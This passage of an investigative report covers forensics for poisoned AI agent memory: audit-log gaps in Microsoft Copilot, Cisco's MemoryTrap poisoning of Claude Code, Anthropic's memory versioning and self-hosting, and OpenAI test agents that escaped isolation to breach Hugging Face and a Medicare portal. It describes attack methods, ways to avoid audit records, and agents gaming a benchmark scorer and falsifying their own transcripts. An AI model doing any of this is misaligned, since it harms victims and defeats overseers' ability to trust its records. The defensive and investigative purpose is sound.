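The same tools can delete a planted memory, but doing so could put other evidence at risk. Microsoft instructs administrators to remove any legal holds and retention policies from the mailbox before they delete Copilot data, and to restore them afterwards. While the holds are off, the user could delete chats that the company still needs. Deleting the original chat instead does not remove the memory.

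### Missing changes in Copilot Studio

Customers can build their own agents with Copilot Studio, and Purview is supposed to log changes to those agents. Researchers at the cloud monitoring company Datadog tested this by changing an agent's settings and waiting 24 hours for the records. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026), they reported that no records appeared when they changed how the agent authenticated users, changed its conversation logging, shared it with other people, or published a new version.

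Together, these gaps could hide an attack. Someone with editing rights to an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off conversation logging and publish the changed agent. The attacker could then question it anonymously and extract its data. Purview would have no record of the changes. It would also miss the questions, because it logs Copilot interactions only for authenticated users.

Datadog noticed the problem on 29 August 2025 and reported it on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "Important", and fixed the logging by 5 October. Datadog confirmed the fix in mid-October, but by 13 November two of the four events (changes to authentication and to conversation logging) had stopped appearing. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix. In March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, although Datadog still found the events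 missing some or all of the time. Datadog's account, published on 10 March, doesn't mention any notice from Microsoft to customers or establish how long the gap existed before Datadog found it.

Datadog Security Labs still recommend searching for the two unreliable events. A match is useful, but an empty result tells an investigator much less than it should. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that someone made the change, and $d$ the probability that the log would record it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that someone made the change anyway is

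$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the investigator initially puts the probability that the memory was poisoned at 20%. If the log records 99% of changes, an empty search result lowers that probability to about 0.25%. If the log records half of them, the probability falls only to 11%. If it records none, as in Datadog's first tests, the probability stays at 20%.

An investigator can also check sign-ins to Copilot Studio and its general activity records, which show who was working there at the time but not what they changed. A saved copy of the agent's settings would show whether the login requirement had been removed, but probably not by whom.

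Some records are missing even when the system works as designed. Copilot Studio's logging excludes some channels and records activity only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. Purview began to log administrators' management of Copilot agents only between late October and mid-November 2025, according to Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025), so an empty search for the previous summer does not show that administrators made no changes. In a later test, *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (Asböck, 2026) found records of some blocked agents but none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents.

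### A summary with no record of the file

The other gap affected Copilot itself. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without creating the expected audit entry. He found that he could make this happen by asking Copilot not to link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he points out that an employee about to leave and start a competitor could have used this to read company files without leaving a record in the audit log.

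Korman reported the flaw the same day. Copilot's behaviour changed within a week, and Microsoft told him a full fix would follow on 17 August. Microsoft rated this flaw "important" as well. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online also reported, in *AI assistant*, that Microsoft had not informed affected customers or the public.

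The fix reached everyone automatically, so Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a software update. But the fix couldn't add the missing information to old records, and customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to doubt those records. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier, so the flaw probably affected records for a long time.

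Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes an empty audit log, whereas Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes audit events with incomplete contents. If the second description is right, Purview recorded the conversation but left out the file. An investigator who searched for the file would find nothing, but could find the chat by searching for the employee and then try to retrieve its text.

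The same gap could mislead someone investigating a poisoned memory. Suppose the attacker's instructions were in a shared document, and the employee asked Copilot for a summary that didn't link to it. The audit record would not list the document, and the investigator might conclude that the false memory came from the employee.

How often this happened is unknown. Korman found the flaw by accident and concluded that most Copilot customers' logs were probably wrong, but he doesn't say what share of ordinary requests triggered it. Under the default retention period, the last affected records expired in February 2026. Only companies that chose to keep their logs longer, perhaps for legal reasons, still have them, and those companies most need to know about the gap.

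### Reasons to record less

A complete log would also create problems. Microsoft's guidance lists cost, privacy and data minimisation (keeping no more personal data than necessary) among the trade-offs. People ask Copilot about salaries, illnesses and disputes with colleagues. The data analysis company Splunk argues in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that putting the text of these conversations in a general audit log would be a major violation of privacy, and that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could read all of it.

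That is a good reason to keep the text in the mailbox, where fewer people can search it, but a weaker reason for having no memory records at all. Purview already logs chats without their text, and Microsoft could log memory writes the same way, recording an identifier for the entry, the time and the chat that produced it. An investigator with the right permissions could then look up the text when necessary.

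The volume of records is a better argument against logging every retrieval. If 10,000 employees each send Copilot 20 prompts a day, and each prompt brings ten memories into the context, logging each retrieval separately would add two million records a day. Microsoft could reduce this to 200,000 by listing the ten memories' identifiers in one record per prompt, or avoid new records by adding the list to the existing record of the chat.

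Keeping old versions of memories harms privacy more directly. An employee might tell Copilot about a medical condition and later delete the entry, but her employer would still have a copy. A company could limit the harm by deleting old versions after a fixed period and restricting who can read them. But if that period were 180 days, an investigator who started seven months after someone deleted a poisoned entry would find neither the entry nor the audit record of the chat that created it.

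## Claude: memory on the enterprise's machine, at the provider, and self-hosted

Copilot customers have to let Microsoft host the memory, but Anthropic's customers have some choice. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, writes its memory to files on the developer's computer. Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents in the cloud, keeps memory on Anthropic's systems. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting selected customers run that service themselves. Because one company makes all three, comparing them shows fairly directly how an investigation depends on who holds the records.

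### MemoryTrap

Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found a way to poison Claude Code's memory, and Cisco named the method MemoryTrap. In the version they tested, Claude Code kept notes in memory files for each project and loaded their first 200 lines into the system prompt.

The attack starts with a software project that contains a malicious package. A developer downloads the project and asks Claude Code to set it up. Claude Code notices that some packages are missing and offers to install them, and the developer agrees. The installer, npm, lets a package run its own script during installation, so the attacker's code now runs with the developer's permissions. It makes three changes:

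- It overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer.
- It adds a hook that runs before each prompt and puts the attacker's text into the context.
- It edits the command line's startup settings so that Claude Code's automatic memory comes back on at every launch, even if the developer has turned it off.

Habler and Chang first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted bad security practices. When they asked where to keep the secret key for an outside service, Claude Code recommended a source file in the project's shared history, advised against the safer alternatives, and gave no warning.

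One approved installation therefore affected every project on the computer in every later session, even after restarts. Habler told Help Net Security that a poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to subagents, which a main agent starts for background work. Cisco's demonstration doesn't show this. The attack could still reach colleagues if the developer followed the bad advice and shared the resulting code.

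MemoryTrap requires the attacker to run code on a developer's computer, while MemGhost requires only an email. An attacker who can run code there can also steal files or change source code directly. Poisoning the memory mainly helps him stay hidden, because the bad advice comes from a tool the developer trusts and continues after she deletes the malicious project.

Anthropic responded with version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, which no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. Cisco says this "significantly reduces" the problem, since the model should now give the memory files less authority. A script can still write to the files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user of the computer, that scripts running as the user may change settings and memories by design, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

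Anthropic's position is common in computer security, and Claude Code could hardly defend its files against every program the user runs. But the developer in this attack installed the package because Claude Code suggested it, so the advice to check packages first is harder to follow than it sounds.

Cisco doesn't report repeating the attack on the new version or mention any change to hooks. An investigator should therefore examine the hooks and startup settings as well as the memory files. Deleting only the poisoned memories could leave a hook that puts the same text back into the context.

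### What the files on a laptop can show

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) catalogues the files that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a computer. Kramer, who works for the security company SpecterOps, also released a toolkit of the same name that finds these files and ranks them by likely value. The toolkit has one part for people who simulate attacks and another for defenders, both using the same list of files. The table combines his catalogue with the memory files from Cisco's research.

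| Files | What an investigator can learn | What an intruder can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | What the user asked for, which commands the agent ran and what they returned | Code, internal addresses and any passwords that appeared in the conversation |
| Session lists and history | When the agent worked, and on which projects | Which users and computers are worth more attention |
| Settings and permissions | Which folders the agent trusted and which commands needed no approval | Actions the agent can take without asking anyone |
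| Login files | Which account the agent used | Tokens that may let him pose as the user |
| Memory files | What the agent will read in its next session | A place to plant instructions |

After an attack like MemoryTrap, the transcript should show that Claude Code suggested the installation, that the user approved it, and which packages the project needed. It probably wouldn't show the change to the memory, because the package's script made it, not the agent. An investigator who searched the transcripts for a memory write might find none and wrongly conclude that the developer had edited the file.

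The company needs a record of which program changed the file. That record has to come from security monitoring on the computer, which the company must set up before the incident. Kramer provides queries for common monitoring tools that alert on activity in these folders, though what a company can monitor varies by operating system.

An intruder with the user's permissions can usually read all these files, as Kramer shows, and MemoryTrap shows that he can rewrite at least some of them. He could probably edit or delete the transcripts too. A company that wants reliable evidence should regularly copy the transcripts and memory files to another system, although somebody could steal them from there too. Backups are especially important for memory because MemoryTrap overwrites the genuine notes, and without an earlier copy the company can't find out what they contained or restore them.

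Investigators also have to be careful with the tools that read these files. An early version of Blacklight's transcript parser counted the agent's messages as the user's, an error Kramer later corrected. In a memory investigation, the same mistake could make an employee appear to be the source of a false claim.

Kramer demonstrated the tools on his own Windows and Mac computers. His work shows what the files can contain, but not how much of that data survives on a typical company laptop when an investigation begins.

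### Memory files on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic released Managed Agents in April 2026 and announced built-in memory for it the same month. The service runs the harness and provides a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands and edit files.

Memory in Managed Agents also consists of text files, but Anthropic keeps them in a memory store on its servers. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a developer attaches a store when creating a session, and the store appears as a folder in the sandbox. The system prompt includes a note on where to find it. The agent opens and edits memories with the same tools it uses for other files. A store can hold 10,000 memories, and a session can use up to eight stores.

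This design makes retrieval easier to investigate than in agents whose harness silently adds memories to the context. The agent reads memory files through tool calls, so the session's record shows each read and its result. Anthropic doesn't describe a separate log of reads for each memory. To find every session that read a false entry, an investigator would have to list the sessions that used the store and search their transcripts. The search would need to cover the entry's text as well as its file name, because a command that searches the whole folder might return a line from the entry without opening the file by name.

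The developer decides whether a session can change a store or only read it, and full access is the default. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warned that a prompt injection could therefore write malicious content to the store, and that later sessions would treat this content as trusted. If the developer chooses read-only access, the sandbox rejects any write, even if the attacker's text persuades Claude to attempt one.

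The manufacturer whose agent recommended a fraudulent supplier could have kept its approved suppliers in a read-only store and given each employee a separate writable store. Then one employee's session could not have added a supplier to everyone's list. But someone would have had to maintain the list by hand, and the company would have lost some of the convenience of an agent that learns.

### Tracing a memory to a session

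Each time a memory changes, the service saves a new version that nobody can edit afterwards, except to remove its content. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, a reference page for developers, lists the information saved with each version: the content, the file's path, a hash (the content's fingerprint), the time, the kind of change, and who made it. Changes can be made by a person, an API key, an automated service account or an agent's session.

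Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. When an agent changes a memory, the version identifies the session but not the person or key that started the session, so the investigator has to look up the session to find out more. The version also doesn't identify the web page or email behind the memory. If the agent read 12 web pages before writing the memory, the investigator has to compare the memory with all 12.

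That comparison is possible because Anthropic keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. If the manufacturer had used Managed Agents, the team could have opened the false entry on day 60, found the day 0 session in its version history and read what the agent's tools had returned. If the agent had fetched the fraudster's page with one of those tools, the transcript should still contain the page's text, even though the page had gone offline.

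These records are much better than what Copilot customers can get from Purview, which had no entries for memory. However, this account of them is based on Anthropic's documentation. Datadog found that Copilot Studio left out events it was supposed to log. A Managed Agents customer could check for similar gaps by having an agent write, read, change and delete a harmless memory, then confirming that each step appears in the records.

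### What a deletion leaves behind

Anthropic keeps each version of a memory for at least 30 days after that version is written. If the memory still exists, Anthropic keeps its recent versions for longer, but doesn't say how many count as recent. The customer can delete records at several levels, with different effects on the evidence.

| Action | What disappears | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a memory | The current entry | A record of the deletion without the text, and earlier versions until they expire |
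| Redact a version | Its text, path, size and hash | Who made the change, and when |
| Archive a store | Nothing, but nobody can edit the store or attach it to new sessions | All its memories and any versions that have not expired |
| Delete a store | All its memories and versions | The transcripts of sessions that used it |
| Delete a session | The transcript | Memory versions that refer to a session nobody can open |

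Deleting a false memory may be riskier than it looks. The 30 days run from when the version was written, not from when someone deletes the memory. If an employee deletes an entry that is $t$ days old and has never changed, Anthropic guarantees that its text will remain in the version history for only

$$\max(0,\ 30 - t)$$

more days. After ten days, that leaves 20. After 60 days, as in the manufacturer's case, it leaves none, because the old version survived only as part of an existing memory. The record of the deletion lasts another 30 days but doesn't contain the text. The company might still find the text in the transcript of the session that wrote it, unless someone has deleted that too.

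The company should therefore export the store and its versions before anyone cleans it up. Both are available through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic recommends exporting versions to keep the history longer.

The service has no restore command, so to return to an earlier state, the customer has to retrieve each old version and write its content back. If an attack changed 200 memories, someone has to do this 200 times or write a program for it. The program also has to delete any entries that didn't exist before the attack.

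Ordinary maintenance can destroy evidence as well. Managed Agents has a feature, "dreaming", that combines scattered memories into a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. Anthropic suggests switching sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the old one. If a poisoned entry were copied into the new store, deleting the old store would remove the versions that linked the entry to its original session. Archiving it would keep those versions for as long as the retention rules allow.

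A customer can't detach a memory store from a running session. To contain an incident, the customer would have to interrupt the session, which Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says developers can do. The customer could also archive the store to prevent further writes, but archiving is permanent.

### Control and convenience

On 11 April 2026 LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, argued that services like Managed Agents take control of memory away from customers. *LangChain Warns AI Agent Memory Lock-In Could Create Vendor Monopolies* (Coleman, 2026) summarises its argument that, because the harness manages the memory, a company that rents the harness also gives up control of the memory. Sarah Wooders of Letta, whose memory system was tested in MemoryDojo, compared adding memory to a finished harness with plugging driving into a car.

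LangChain describes three degrees of dependence. The mildest is an interface that keeps a conversation's state on the provider's servers, so the customer can't move the conversation to another model. The second is a closed harness that handles memory in ways its maker doesn't document. Managed Agents is in the worst category, which Coleman sums up as "zero visibility, zero ownership", because everything, including long-term memory, is behind Anthropic's interface.

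According to Anthropic's documentation, customers can read and export every memory, see its recent history and inspect the session that wrote it. This contradicts the claim about visibility, at least for the current service. The entries are text, so a company could copy them to another product, but they might not have the same effect there because the harness affects how a model uses its memory.

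The argument about control is stronger. Anthropic decides that a version identifies a session rather than a web page, and that old versions may expire after 30 days. A company with an open harness could add a source label to every entry. The manufacturer could have used such labels to list every memory that came from the fraudster's site.

LangChain also reports that Codex produces encrypted summaries during compaction. An investigator who can't read them can't check what the model carried forward from a long session, even if the company has a copy of the file.

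LangChain has a commercial interest in the argument, because it promotes its own open-source harness, Deep Agents, as the solution and sells a service for deploying agents. Its example of the value of memory also weakens its case a little. Harrison Chase of LangChain had an email assistant that had learned his preferences over several months. Someone accidentally deleted it, and a new copy made from the same template worked noticeably worse. The assistant ran on LangChain's own platform, so customers can lose a memory even without a closed provider, and a backup would have helped more than a different vendor.

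The argument for letting the provider host memory is mostly practical. An agent service needs sandboxes, permissions, storage and constant updates, and many companies would do this work badly or not at all. In Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026), Indragie Karunaratne of the software company Sentry says his team used Managed Agents to connect Sentry's existing debugging tool to a Claude agent that writes the fixes. He says this took only weeks, and the team didn't have to maintain the agent infrastructure. Anthropic charges $0.08 for each hour a session runs, on top of the usual price of the model. An agent that ran eight hours a day for 250 days would cost $160 a year in hosting, far less than a security engineer's time.

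Hosting can also protect the evidence. Anthropic keeps the session history outside the sandbox, so a malicious command that the agent runs there can't simply edit the record of what happened. Claude Code's transcripts aren't separated in this way from an attacker's script that runs with the user's permissions.

### Moving the service into the enterprise

Anthropic has given customers more control in two stages. In May 2026 it let them supply their own sandboxes. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that the agent's commands then run on the customer's machines, while Anthropic still runs the harness and stores the session history and memory. For each session, a program on the customer's side downloads a copy of the memory store and sends changes back to Anthropic.

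This helps an investigator because connections that the agent's commands make now start in the company's network, so the company's logs may show which sites the agent visited. But the results of each command still go to Anthropic, and the company depends on Anthropic for the main records of the memory. The company also has to secure its own sandboxes, since Anthropic doesn't inspect them, according to Anthropic's *Security model*.

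*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (Anthropic, 12 November 2026) announced the second stage, a private beta in which customers run the whole service: the server, its database and the machines that carry out the agent's commands. The session history is stored in that database. Customers have to request access to the beta through their Anthropic account team.

| Arrangement | Who stores the memory | Who stores the session history | Where the agent's commands run |
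|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user, in local files | The user, in local files | The user's computer |
| Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's sandboxes |
| Managed Agents with the customer's sandboxes | Anthropic, with a working copy at the enterprise | Anthropic | The enterprise |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Support for memory stores is unconfirmed | The enterprise | The enterprise |

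The uncertainty in the last row matters a great deal for memory poisoning. Anthropic says every part of the service moves to the customer, and names the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German report based on the documentation, lists several features that the self-hosted version lacks, including scheduled runs and notifications to other systems. The list doesn't mention memory stores, but it isn't complete. Anthropic's memory guide explains how to use stores with self-hosted sandboxes, but doesn't say whether they work when the customer hosts the entire service.

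A company should ask Anthropic whether the self-hosted version supports memory stores before it plans around this feature. If it doesn't, the company would have to build its own memory, along with the version history and write log that Anthropic provides in the hosted service.

The session history alone would be a large gain. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service records each tool call and its result, and can export this log to the monitoring tools a company already uses. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) notes that the server never deletes sessions on the basis of age. The manufacturer could have kept the session from day 0 for as long as it liked, without having to contact a support desk or meet a provider's deadline.

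The company would also have to protect those records from its own staff. If it investigated whether an employee had planted the false supplier, an administrator with access to the database might be able to change the evidence. Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs, according to KIberblick, so it couldn't supply an independent copy. The company could instead send the exported log to a separate system that the administrator can't edit.

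### What still leaves the network

Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network, so each request sends out the conversation so far, including the text of any memory file the agent has opened. The customer can send these requests to Anthropic, to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through its own gateway. A gateway can save the exact context of each request, which could give an investigator another useful record.

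Requests that go straight to Anthropic also carry identifiers for the session, the agent and its environment. Vonk found no setting that removes them. The identifiers contain no names or text, but they show when the customer's server created them. They could help an investigation if Anthropic kept them and agreed to compare its records with the customer's.

When Anthropic is the model provider, a different Claude model may also answer if a safety filter refuses a request. According to Vonk, the customer gets no notice of the switch and can see it only by reading the session afterwards. This could confuse an investigator who reruns a task to test a suspect memory, because the original answer may have come from another, possibly weaker, model. The customer can turn the feature off.

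Vonk hasn't run the beta, and KIberblick also worked from the documentation. Neither could check what the server actually sends.

The customer also becomes responsible for installing updates, protecting the database and watching for unusual activity. KIberblick adds that the agent's commands run with the permissions of the program that executes them, so only the container or virtual machine around that program limits the damage they can do. Customers can't transfer existing agents and sessions from the hosted service, so a company that switched during an investigation would have to keep its old account open to retain the evidence.

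### Why Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models

Some companies have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which Anthropic discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. The hosted version of Managed Agents doesn't qualify, because it stores transcripts until the customer deletes them. With the self-hosted version, an existing agreement covers requests to Claude as it does the company's other requests.

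A zero-retention agreement protects confidential text, but it also leaves the provider with nothing to give an investigator. If the company keeps no logs of its own, nobody can reconstruct the input the model received when it acted on a poisoned memory.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its strongest models for a different reason. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping that one gets past the safeguards, or split an espionage campaign into many small tasks. A filter that checked each request and then deleted it would miss the pattern.

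The reasoning is sound and also applies to memory poisoning, where the write and its effect can be weeks apart, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period. Anthropic says staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. The policy describes the data as support for Anthropic's safety work and doesn't mention giving customers a copy for their own investigations.

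According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, many banks and other regulated companies accepted the case for monitoring but still could not use the models. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify their own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. They also objected to Anthropic's staff reviewing the data. Rules often limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and the companies already employed people with the right clearance.

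### Monitoring data in the customer's own storage

Anthropic responded in September 2026 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own storage account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse and send any alerts to the customer. Anthropic's employees don't review the data.

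The arrangement separates custody of the data from its analysis. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These companies chose to take part, so their support doesn't show that smaller customers want the same thing. Under this arrangement, a company needs its own staff to review the alerts, so a small company might prefer to have Anthropic review them.

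The stored data could help someone investigate a poisoned memory. If it includes complete prompts, it should show which memories were in the context when the model acted, and the company could copy the relevant part before it expired. But Anthropic designed the system to detect misuse and hasn't said how long the analysis window is. A company should check the format and retention period before relying on the data as its only trace.

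The alerts themselves are less likely to help. They are meant to detect stolen credentials, destructive behavior by agents, and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. A request to buy valves from a fraudulent supplier resembles none of these. The manufacturer would probably still learn about the problem when its order failed to arrive.

The arrangement could also make it harder to notice when the same false claim appears in many companies' memories. If each company stores its own data and receives its own alerts, someone has to compare them across companies. Anthropic's automated systems might be able to do this, but it isn't clear from the published description whether they do.

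Each part of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is optional. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfers. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases and make it broadly available later in autumn 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has met that schedule, so customers should ask when their own access begins. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, but if they want a record of the prompts, they have to keep it themselves.

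## The OpenAI agent breaches of 2026: evidence split between victim and provider

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government health portal and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither breach was a memory poisoning attack, since no outsider had planted anything in the agents' memories. Nor was either victim using the agents as a customer. The cases still matter to an enterprise with a poisoned agent because the victim held part of the evidence and the provider held the rest.

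### How the two companies found out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a particular software vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through flaws in an internal software server. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

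The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Agents were attacking those systems too, but the flagged activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating that activity, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with another company.

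On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

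The two companies could connect their investigations because the same credentials, account and server name appeared in both sets of records. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert that led OpenAI to those credentials would not have gone off.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

By 16 July Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events. It used language models to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

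A later, more detailed timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, shows that much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own logs. The agents had taken over another organisation's test environment, used it as a base, and left logs there that a more careful attacker might not have left. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while fighting the intrusion and matched them with its own platform's logs.

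Hugging Face could establish from this material which systems the attack had reached. The only customer content it found to be involved was five datasets that seemed connected to cybersecurity benchmarks. It could also check whether its public models and software packages had been tampered with, which no one could have determined from OpenAI's transcripts. But it had to infer the motive, and concluded that "the agent" had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions.

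### What only OpenAI's transcripts could show

OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' runs, including their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It shared some of them with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that "the agent" was about 700 agents, part of a group of roughly 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through OpenAI's software server.

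| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents were they? | Unknown on 16 July | OpenAI's: about 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How did they work together? | Many short-lived sandboxes, described as one agent system | Messages in which agents shared tools and assigned one another tasks |
| What were they trying to do? | Inferred from the files they looked for | Written reasoning and messages |
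| What did they reach? | Logs of the affected servers, and checks for tampering | Commands they issued and results they received |
| Were there earlier signs? | None reported | Several from May onwards |

The transcripts also changed the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the data that counts as proof of success in ExploitGym. They could have submitted it, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find records of other ExploitGym runs and learn from them how the scoring worked.

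OpenAI's report, like Hugging Face's timeline, describes an attempt to steal solutions. Some agents may have been after solutions and others after the scoring method, so both accounts could be partly true. But Wijk and colleagues' account fits better with another of OpenAI's findings. No model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent given one of them would have more use for a way to fool the scorer, because a solution may not exist.

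Only OpenAI could have known about the earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the software server crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

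### The investigators' access

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had led the attack. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The larger set made a considerable difference. The investigators had thought the word PHASEONE in the messages meant a stage of some project, and learned only on the last visit that it was usually the name of an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

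OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting it to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window that starts on 7 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from then or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report and, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

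METR had earlier called for much broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would also trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR accepted that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

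Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and write that the report discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some editing decisions. A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted access, legally required if necessary, like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

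The terms probably did little to weaken the answers on coordination and motive, where the investigators had ample data. They mattered more because they prevented outsiders from asking other questions, including whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of similar incidents. OpenAI already knew about the Australian portal by the last visit in mid-August.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

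Even the provider's half of the record contained false entries. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them and found one that made a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain such false tool calls. The ones investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators saw no sign of larger deceptions but couldn't rule them out.

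OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems to contradict the 96 transcripts. Perhaps OpenAI means that no agent edited a log afterward, and Wijk and colleagues didn't find any agent doing that either. But an unedited log can still be wrong if the tool that reports to it has been compromised.

The transcripts also had gaps, partly because restarts had wiped recent activity, and some seem to have been cut off early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages.

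Most transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in one early draft, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the model but aren't confident they would have. OpenAI had to turn off the model's cyber filters before they could use it properly. Hugging Face, the victim, had run into similar filters while the attacker was still unidentified, and nobody had turned them off for it.

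### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent questions about public spending on medicine in an internal test. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal holds no personal records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

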